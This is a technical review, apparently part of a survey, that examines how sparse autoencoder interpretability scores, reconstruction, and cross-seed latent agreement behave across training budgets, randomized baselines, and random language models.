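$U$ is the number of unique activations, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how fast repeats lose their value. The simpler of the two fits gives $R^* = 13.7$, which makes 5 million activations shown 100 times worth about 73 million fresh ones, 25 million shown 20 times worth about 280 million, and 50 million shown ten times worth about 380 million. A hundredfold range in unique activations would therefore shrink to about a sevenfold range in their fresh equivalents. These figures are rough because the formula describes reconstruction in a different language model, and because a version in which $R^*$ falls as the SAE gets wider fits better.

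### Scores at each budget

Loss recovered is close to the reference even at the smallest token budget. For the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, it is 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at both 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 at 500 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, compared with 1.3% at 500 million, so its error is about 60% larger.

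Autointerp scores for the same SAE are 0.815, 0.833, 0.835 and 0.821. The last score, from training on the most tokens, is lower than the two before it. With $k = 160$, the scores are 0.758, 0.779, 0.778 and 0.800, and training on the most tokens gives the highest score. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from many such cases that more data doesn't consistently improve the descriptions of latents.

That conclusion is right for budgets above 50 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B but too strong for smaller ones. All 16 ReLU and BatchTopK configurations on that model score higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, by an average of 0.020 for ReLU and 0.032 for BatchTopK. At 50 million tokens, the average gaps to the 500-million-token scores are 0.006 and 0.003, and neither is statistically significant in the paper's paired tests.

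Results also depend on the language model. The table shows the change in autointerp averaged over all BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka configurations. It leaves out the ReLU SAEs because their L0 can shift a lot with the budget (from 502 to 788 in one Qwen3-8B configuration).

| Language model | Change from 5 to 50 million tokens | Configurations that rose | Change from 50 to 500 million tokens | Configurations that rose |
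|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | +0.036 | 12 of 12 | +0.025 | 12 of 12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.019 | 10 of 12 | −0.002 | 4 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.008 | 4 of 6 | −0.012 | 0 of 6 |

On Pythia-160M, the autointerp score rises with every increase in training budget shown here. On Gemma-2-2B it levels off by about 50 million tokens, and on Qwen3-8B it falls beyond that point. Many of the individual differences are smaller than the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison, but noise is very unlikely to explain why all twelve differences on Pythia-160M are increases.

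The Pythia-160M BatchTopK SAEs trained on more tokens are sparser, which could raise the score without any improvement in the latents. This effect is probably small, because sparsity hardly affects the score at 500 million tokens and 16,384 latents, where the SAE with an L0 of 205 scores 0.807 and the one with an L0 of 125 scores 0.802.

Some scores get worse with more training data. In the Gemma-2-2B ReLU SAEs, feature absorption rises by about 0.10 on average between 5 and 500 million tokens. Absorption may help explain Chanin's finding that SCR falls during training in BatchTopK SAEs, which could mean that general latents lose some of their cases to narrower ones. In the BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$ on Gemma-2-2B, the absorbed share rises from 0.10 to 0.25 between the smallest and largest token counts, while SCR falls from 0.33 to 0.26. In the corresponding Matryoshka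 SAE, absorption falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and SCR rises from 0.40 to 0.43. We would expect this pattern if the SCR decline were partly real, but absorption doesn't fully explain the decline, because in the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 160$ SCR falls even further while absorption hardly changes.

### Matching latents to the reference

In the table below, a latent has an agreed counterpart if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same reference latent. It is shared if it also passes the 0.7 similarity threshold.

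| Language model and design | Agreed counterpart, 5 → 50 million | Shared, 5 million | Shared, 25 million | Shared, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6% → 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2% → 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1% → 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9% → 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2% → 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
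| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The values in every row increase with the number of training tokens, even for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, where autointerp scores stop improving. An SAE can therefore match the reference's autointerp score about as well while most of its latents point in noticeably different directions.

In two examples from the Gemma-2-2B ReLU SAEs, the pair of latents with the higher similarity also has the closer descriptions. Latent 1507 of the 5-million-token SAE fires on comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" or "as". Its counterpart in the reference SAE has nearly the same description, and their average encoder and decoder similarity is above 0.8. Latent 411 fires on words about medicine, particularly cancer, disease and research, but its counterpart, latent 2629, fires on mathematical expressions, code snippets and formatting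 symbols. Their descriptions are unrelated even though their average similarity is between 0.4 and 0.6, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The paper gives only one pair from each of three similarity ranges, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

Features missing from the training data can't explain most of the unshared latents. Koriagin and colleagues point out that a feature present on a fraction $p$ of tokens is absent from $U$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would be missing from 5 million samples about 61% of the time, and repeating those samples wouldn't add it. But in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about once every 205 tokens, or about 24,000 times in 5 million. Some latents fire far less often, but nearly all of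 them would have to be that rare to explain why only 2% are shared.

The two SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights. Latent 1507 matches latent 1507 in the reference, and in a third example latent 2782 matches latent 2782. With different random starting weights, a given match would have the same number in both SAEs at most once in 16,384 cases. The percentages therefore don't measure how well latents would reappear after a fresh random start, which would probably be a harder test.

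Using the same initialization for both SAEs could also inflate the ReLU figures. A latent that never fires keeps its starting direction, so if it is dead in both SAEs, the two copies match almost perfectly and count as shared even though neither learned anything. The BatchTopK SAEs have AuxK, an added loss that trains dead latents, but the paper lists no such loss for the ReLU SAEs.

The Qwen3-8B results fit this explanation. At 5 million tokens, about a third of the latents in each design have an agreed counterpart with a similarity above 0.3. More than half of those ReLU latents have similarities above 0.7, compared with one in thirty for BatchTopK. Latents that never moved would produce such a cluster of near-identical directions, although frequent latents that both SAEs learned well could too. Repeating the matching with only live latents would distinguish the two possibilities.

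### When the latents should agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data should end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. As the amount of data grows, the two sets of encoder directions become identical apart from numbering, and so do the decoder directions, if four assumptions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same design and minimise the same loss.
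- With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the true average loss, for all possible weights at once.
- Training gets ever closer to the best possible solution for its sample.
- Only one set of directions achieves the lowest true loss, apart from numbering, and clearly different sets have clearly higher loss.

The proof bounds how far the trained SAE can be from the lowest possible true loss $R^\star$. Let $a$ be the largest gap between the sample loss and the true loss, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the sample's best solution. The true loss of the trained SAE is then at most

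$$R^\star + 2a + \eta$$

Under the second assumption, $a$ shrinks to zero, and under the third, so does $\eta$. Both SAEs therefore approach the lowest true loss, which only one set of directions can achieve under the fourth assumption.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for real SAEs. Training can settle in different solutions, and SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only some of their latents. The theorem also gives no rate, so it can't predict how many latents should match at 5 or 50 million tokens. It is mainly useful for separating two possible reasons for a mismatch, which are too little data and a loss that doesn't single out one set of latents. The rise from 2% to 29% shows that data matters, but not that the figure would approach 100% with more of it. Training a second SAE on 500 million tokens of different text would show how high a match rate to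 expect. If only 40% of its latents matched the reference, 29% at 50 million tokens would be most of the achievable match rate.

### Choosing varied activations

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing varied activations with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen. It gave a higher autointerp score than random sampling at the same budget in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. In the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, it lowered loss recovered at 5 million tokens from 0.979 with random sampling to 0.951, which more than doubles the unrecovered loss.

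Activations far from all others tend to be long vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, the selected activations were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream at 5 million tokens, and 19% longer at 50 million. An SAE trained on the selected activations does not reconstruct ordinary ones well because its training data includes too few of them.

The higher autointerp scores are partly a side effect of sparsity. On ordinary text, the SAE in that example has an L0 of 51, although it was trained with $k = 80$. At evaluation, a BatchTopK SAE compares each latent value with a threshold estimated during training, instead of ranking the values in a batch. Activations with large norms produce large latent values, which probably raise this threshold, so the latent values from ordinary activations exceed it less often.

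In some configurations, the change in sparsity accounts for nearly all of the gain from farthest-point sampling. At 50 million tokens and 16,384 latents, random sampling scores 0.835 at an L0 of 80 and 0.778 at an L0 of 160. Farthest-point sampling with $k = 160$ has an L0 of 116 and scores 0.811. Interpolating between the two random-sampling results gives about 0.805 at that L0, so the choice of activations adds almost nothing. But in the Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$, farthest-point sampling raises the score at 5 million tokens from 0.772 to 0.873. The random-sampling results suggest that a lower L0 alone would produce a much smaller gain, so the method seems to help some SAEs learn latents that are easier to describe.

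Autointerp scores can therefore rise while an SAE gets worse at representing the language model's usual activations. A small set of distinctive, strongly firing latents can score well even if together they miss much of what the activations contain. A rise in autointerp scores during training is weak evidence that the SAE has improved unless reconstruction holds steady or improves and L0 stays the same.

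### Why autointerp rises within a run but not reliably across budgets

Chanin says that autointerp scores rise throughout runs of 1.5 billion tokens on Gemma-2-2B. Ghosh and colleagues used the same layer of the same model, but their scores hardly change after 50 million tokens.

The two results may not conflict, because the comparison across budgets is too coarse to detect a small gain. In the eight BatchTopK and Matryoshka configurations on Gemma-2-2B, the designs Chanin also used, autointerp changes by an average of −0.001 between 50 and 500 million tokens. The eight differences vary enough that the true average gain could be as large as about 0.009. Chanin's long runs have many snapshots each, so a slow rise of that size could be visible in them. This seems the most likely explanation for Gemma-2-2B, but without numbers for Chanin's autointerp curves we can't check whether the rise after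 50 million tokens is that small.

If the small runs repeated their activations, autointerp might instead rise within a run mainly because the SAE gets more updates. Updates and the variety of the data increase together within a run, whereas only the variety would change across these budgets. Koriagin and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They held the number of presentations at 640 million, scored 24 SAEs trained on between 5 and 640 million unique activations, and report that autointerp stayed high throughout. Variety still had some effect, since the score didn't come close to its best until 40 million unique activations in the narrowest SAEs and 160 million in the wider ones. However, they trained each SAE only once, and they didn't run the most important test of this explanation, which is how autointerp changes with the number of presentations.

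The learning rate probably explains less. Each SAE in the budget comparison should have finished its learning rate decay, while most of Chanin's snapshots were taken while the rate was constant. Decay could bring the small-budget SAEs closer to their best scores and so narrow the gaps between budgets. But decay can't have caused the rise Chanin describes before 1.2 billion tokens, because the rate didn't change during that time.

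None of this explains the fall on Qwen3-8B, where autointerp drops by an average of 0.018 after 50 million tokens at a target L0 of 160, but by only 0.006 at a target of 80. More data may activate rare latents that are harder to describe, which would lower the average even if no existing latent got worse. Alternatively, latents that fire often may gradually gain exceptions that a short description can't capture. Scoring the same latents at each budget could distinguish these explanations. Many latents can be matched by number across budgets because the SAEs apparently share their starting weights.

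## Interpretability scores without full training

An autointerp score that barely changes during training may mean that the SAE found good latents early, or that the score would have been high whatever the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second possibility by freezing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained complete SAEs on language models with random weights. Average autointerp scores were close to normal in both experiments. But SAEs whose encoder directions never change score much lower, so training does contribute something to the score.

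### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues compare fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values. The encoder learns as usual, so training still decides which inputs make each latent fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can turn, but after each step the training code pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8. The encoder learns as usual.
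- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the decoder and the thresholds for firing learn.

Every version was trained on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and settings. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents.

The autointerp test used 200 live latents from each SAE at an L0 of 160. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 passages on which it fires most strongly, then used the description to judge whether the latent fires on each of 100 new passages, half of which make it fire. Random guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averages 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Both figures come from a single run. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 is borderline.

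The frozen encoder does much worse. Only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, so its average score is at most 0.79, even if all of those score 1 and the rest score exactly 0.7. Freezing the encoder therefore lowers the average by at least 0.11. This comparison is more relevant than the one for the decoder, because autointerp depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that restricting the decoder changes the score so little.

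### Probing and causal editing

The table gives the other results for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer, averaged over three random starts.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

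Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. No single baseline does well on everything, since the frozen decoder is far behind on RAVEL and the soft-frozen decoder is behind on probing.

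The gaps also look larger when measured from the accuracy of raw activation entries, which is a sensible floor. Karvonen and colleagues found that accuracy to be 0.65. If it carries over to this setting, full training adds about 0.07, the frozen decoder achieves a little over half of that gain, and the other two baselines achieve almost none of it.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it never changes the intended attribute and never disturbs the others. One frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B, for example, explains none of the variance and has a probing accuracy of 0.500, but still scores 0.485 on RAVEL. In the table, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. On the other two layers tested (layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B), even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so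 a baseline that did nothing would score just slightly lower.

Across all three layers, the fully trained SAE is significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. None of the six RAVEL comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder shows a significant difference. With only three random starts per SAE, this is weak evidence that the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs are equally good, though the soft-frozen decoder's RAVEL scores are hard to dismiss.

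### How far a soft-frozen latent can move

Korznikov and colleagues describe the soft-frozen decoder as making very small adjustments to random directions. They calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that a given feature direction lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. From this they infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly random directions.

The calculation is right about exact alignment, but a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a turn of 37 degrees. A direction $d$ at the edge of the permitted range around its start $d_0$ has the form

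$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $d_0$. In 2,304 dimensions nearly every feature direction is almost perpendicular to $d_0$, so training can choose a $u$ that points at the feature. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with 0.02 or so for a random direction. It can't reach the feature, but it can learn a great deal about where the feature is.

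A tighter limit allows less of this, but at a minimum cosine of 0.95 the latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, probing from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues stress how small the last two drops are. They don't report autointerp scores for the tighter limits, which would show whether the score of 0.88 depends on how far the latents can turn.

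None of the three baselines is an untrained SAE. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains about 170 million encoder weights on 500 million tokens. The only SAEs in the paper with entirely random weights were applied to CLIP, a vision model, and were compared with trained SAEs by eye. Some trained latents at two of the four layers show clearer concepts than the random ones, while many at the other two are ambiguous.

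### What random directions can do by themselves

Reconstruction with random directions is easier than it sounds, because the SAE can choose from so many. The cosine between a random direction and a given input has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. Among 73,728 random directions, the 160 best aligned with the input have cosines above about 0.06, and the squares of those cosines add up to roughly $S = 0.69$. Suppose an SAE adds these 160 directions together, each in proportion to its cosine, and scales the result as well as possible. It then explains a share of the input's squared length equal to

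$$\frac{S}{1 + S} \approx 0.41$$

This SAE has learned only one scaling constant. Its explained variance is about the same as that of the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which is 0.430. The 0.570 in the table comes from directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they already contain some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize a similar mechanism, in which the encoder mainly learns to select from a rich random dictionary.

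Selection also helps explain why a latent with a random encoder direction can be easy to describe. A latent fires only on the inputs that lie furthest along its encoder direction. Activations of the same word in different sentences tend to be similar, so if one occurrence of "small" lies far along that direction, most others probably do too. The latent then fires on "small" and little else, and a language model can describe it well. This doesn't happen for every random direction, which fits the finding that only about 30% of frozen-encoder latents score above 0.7.

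Korznikov and colleagues also used synthetic data to show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features. They mixed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The features were therefore recoverable in this case, and BatchTopK's failure came from its design or how it was trained. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent features. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions.

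### Language models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its checkpoint before any training, a version with new random weights throughout, and a version with new random weights everywhere except the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). They also included a negative control in which a token has no consistent embedding.

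In the autointerp tests, a judge decides either whether a passage makes the latent fire or whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which it fires. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. In many settings, SAEs on random models score about as high as SAEs on trained ones, and for the 410-million-parameter model the scores do not distinguish the two. The control scores low, so the method can detect latents with no describable pattern.

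Most of these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, and repeating part of the experiment with a billion gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on just one million tokens for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. These SAEs' autointerp scores were only slightly lower than usual in the earliest layers. Those layers are closest to the token embeddings, so an SAE there may need little training to find latents for single tokens. The scores fell sharply in later layers, so much of the score there does depend on training the SAE.

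Random layers can preserve structure in their input. If an activation is a sparse mixture of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which mixes new directions with the same sparse coefficients. An SAE can therefore find patterns that come from the text and the embeddings, even when the model has computed nothing useful with them. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small experiments that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

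The latents they show for random models support this. Each of nine latents fires on a single repeated token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers", in its three strongest examples. A single-token latent can still get a poor description. One fires on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but the describing model labeled it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

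To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. High entropy alone means little, because a latent that fires at random also has it. The interesting latents have both high entropy and a high autointerp score, which means that a description fits many different tokens. In random models, autointerp scores tend to fall as entropy rises. In the trained model this trend is weaker, and some latents are high on both. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, but it shows a difference between trained and random models that the average score does not.

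### Replies

Researchers discussed the first version of the random-transformer paper in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. In several replies, they accept the results but blame the way people evaluate SAEs. One researcher argues that random models still produce single-token latents, which are the easiest kind for a language model to describe, and points out that the sampled latents in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. The same researcher says that an SAE on a random transformer wouldn't have, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text.

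That reply also includes a quote about a control experiment in Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023. The researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents. Other latents fired on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. This is evidence that people reading latents one by one can see a difference that an average autointerp score may not show. The evidence is informal, though, and depends on the judgement of researchers who knew which model was random.

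Heap and colleagues largely agree with this reading, and say that SAEs may capture information from trained models beyond what random ones contain. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs. The disagreement is mostly about how much confidence past autointerp results deserved. The critics have the better case here, because a score that a random model can match is not good evidence of learned concepts.

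### Reading a training curve against a baseline

The SAEBench version of autointerp, which Chanin used at successive checkpoints, leaves less room for improvement than the balanced test of Korznikov and colleagues. An SAE with random weights already scores near 0.7 on the SAEBench version, and only four of the 14 passages make the latent fire. Suppose better descriptions raise the share of firing passages that the judge recognises from 10% early in training to 50% later, with no change in false alarms. The SAEBench score then rises by $0.4 \times 4/14$, or 0.11, while the score on a test where half the passages make the latent fire rises by 0.20.

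The latents can also change a lot while the curve stays flat. A latent could fire on the word "small" early in training and on any mention of a modest amount by the end, and score 0.9 both times. This would not change the average score, though it would raise the entropy. Similarly, when Ghosh and colleagues compared token budgets, they found that the latents changed much more than most scores did.

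Reconstruction can also level off before the decoder directions settle. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE whose explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of training (25 million tokens), 0.82 after 10%, and 0.86 at the end. They report that most decoder directions were still close to their starting values at both early checkpoints. It is unclear how close, because the cosines at 10% are given as near 0.8 in the text but near 1 in the figure's caption. They interpret this as lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss through small changes to its starting weights. They didn't score these checkpoints with autointerp, so the result doesn't show whether the latents were already easy to describe.

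Scores for individual latents can be useful even when the average isn't. For example, the frozen encoder has a minority of clear latents among many poor ones, and its average would hide them. But a single latent's score is reliable only if the test has enough passages. At a true accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.11 with the 14 passages in the SAEBench test and 0.04 with 100. If one latent's score rose from 0.75 to 0.90 between two checkpoints, the change could easily be noise with 14 passages, but 100 passages per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect it.

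## Agreement between independently trained autoencoders

A latent with a good description may still depend on the random weights from which training started. To test this, researchers train a second SAE on the same activations from different starting weights and check whether the latent reappears. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that they shared only about 30% of their latents. Agreement between runs rises with training, and in some experiments it starts to rise only after reconstruction has stopped improving.

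### Latents that two runs share

Paulo and Belrose compare two runs that use the same data in the same order and differ only in the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They count a latent as shared using the same strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues applied to token budgets.

SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M for 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents. Two long runs on identical data can therefore differ in more than half of their latents.

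Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be far more likely to reappear than others.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated that likelihood for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95:

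$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $s$ contains any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the anchor latent's direction, and 0 otherwise. The average $\hat{p}_i$ is the latent's reappearance probability. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer).

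The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same settings, so these shares are uncertain.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a much smaller share of unstable latents than the 35% that Paulo and Belrose found. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since Gerasimov and colleagues compare decoder directions but not the encoder. Their share was 8% to 11% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M. They also read the activations after a whole layer, whereas Paulo and Belrose read the output of the feedforward network inside it.

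### How agreement grows with training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, training a separate set of SAEs for each. The unstable share falls early and then levels off near 8%, while the stable share keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The late gains must therefore come mainly from latents between the two groups, which make up roughly 40% of the SAE at a billion tokens.

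A shortage of examples can't explain most of the remaining unstable latents. On average, they fire on 0.18% of tokens, or 18 million times in 10 billion tokens.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared checkpoints instead of separate budgets. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three random starts and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in both of the other runs, a looser test than 91 matches out of 95. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$.

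At both settings, the share of stable latents rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Among latents that fired often enough and matched in either both or neither of the two other runs, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion. This is the closest any measurement on language-model SAEs has come so far to showing a stage in training.

However, a threshold can make steady improvement look like an S-curve. Suppose the best-match cosines of the latents follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, and their mean rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The share above 0.7 then goes from 2% to 9%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 91%. It rises fastest in the middle even though the directions improve at a constant rate. Lim and colleagues also have only six checkpoints, spaced 50 to 300 million tokens apart. Plotting the mean cosine at more closely spaced checkpoints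 would show whether the improvement itself speeds up.

At $k = 256$, agreement stayed near zero throughout training, and only 3.4% of latents were stable at the end. Most latents in that SAE were dead or nearly dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher $k$, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

### The level expected by chance

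Many studies report an average similarity instead of a count above a threshold, usually the mean maximum cosine similarity, which averages over greedy matches. Two random dictionaries score well above zero on this measure because each latent is matched to the most similar of thousands.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that it exceeds $t$ is therefore about $e^{-dt^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that changes slowly with $t$. Among $n$ candidate partners, the expected number above $t$ is $n e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best partner lies roughly where this number falls to one:

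$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

For 2,048 latents in 128 dimensions, the formula gives $\sqrt{15.25/128}$, or about 0.35. This is somewhat too high because of the omitted factor, and a more exact calculation gives 0.30. An early forum replication, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, found that many latents in 128 dimensions had best matches between 0.25 and 0.4, and notes that random directions would give similar values. For the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives only 0.16.

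A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in all these cases. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no latent had a partner above 0.7.

### Reconstruction settles first

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) compares cross-seed similarity with the chance level during training. The main experiment uses 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stops improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point, the decoder directions of different runs are still no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, their similarity then rises for more than 1,000 epochs and levels off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level.

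These figures imply a chance level of 0.299, which is what 2,048 latents would produce. The final similarity is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Later epochs repeat the same data, so the long rise in similarity must come from additional updates rather than new examples.

The JumpReLU SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tracked during training suggests why. It reconstructed well while most of its decoder directions were still near their random initialization, so two such SAEs trained from different seeds would agree about as well as two random dictionaries.

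Liu also tested SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. On layer 21 of the largest, SAEs of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level when trained for long enough. These ratios are higher than in the small transformer, but they don't necessarily mean better agreement, because the chance level is lower in a wider model. The widest SAE had ten times as many latents as the activations' effective number of dimensions. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so this SAE had at most 10,240 latents, which puts the chance level at 0.12 or less and the final similarity at about 0.56 or less. Ratios to chance are useful for tracking one SAE design on one model, but they can mislead when activation sizes differ.

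The result also qualifies Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs agree less. In Liu's experiments, an apparent limit on width disappeared with more training, so wider SAEs may agree less partly because they need longer training.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay. When SAEs were trained on a limited set of stored activations, reconstruction could seem to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

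Together, these experiments are good evidence that different measures level off at different times. In Liu's small transformer, those times differ by a factor of more than fifty in epochs, which is too much for noise to explain. The gap may be narrower in language-model SAEs trained on fresh text, where reconstruction also keeps improving for longer.

### A false peak after resampling

Resampling, which resets dead latents during training, can make two runs look much more alike than they are. In Liu's experiment, it raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, while ordinary training reached 0.73 after more than a thousand epochs. The similarity between the resampled SAEs then fell below that of the SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the peak to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

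A likely cause is that both runs reset their dead latents towards the same inputs. Resampling usually picks inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly, and early in training these are probably much the same for two SAEs. Copying them into the decoder would immediately give the two dictionaries nearly identical directions. The measure may add to the effect because it lets many latents in one run match the same latent in the other. If 50 reset latents in one run cluster around a single direction, they can all match one similar latent in the other run.

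Anyone who stopped training at the peak would have concluded that the SAE was highly reproducible. Researchers who see a sudden rise in agreement should therefore check whether it coincides with the training code resetting latents and whether it persists after further training.

### What stable latents have in common

Stable latents in the GPT-2 experiment fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, but frequency alone predicts stability poorly. Lim and colleagues' frequency-based classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one in only 61% of cases. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents reappeared in every run and the rarest in none, but that many unmatched latents fired more often than matched ones. These results don't fit well with a simple account in which frequent latents settle first and rare ones follow.

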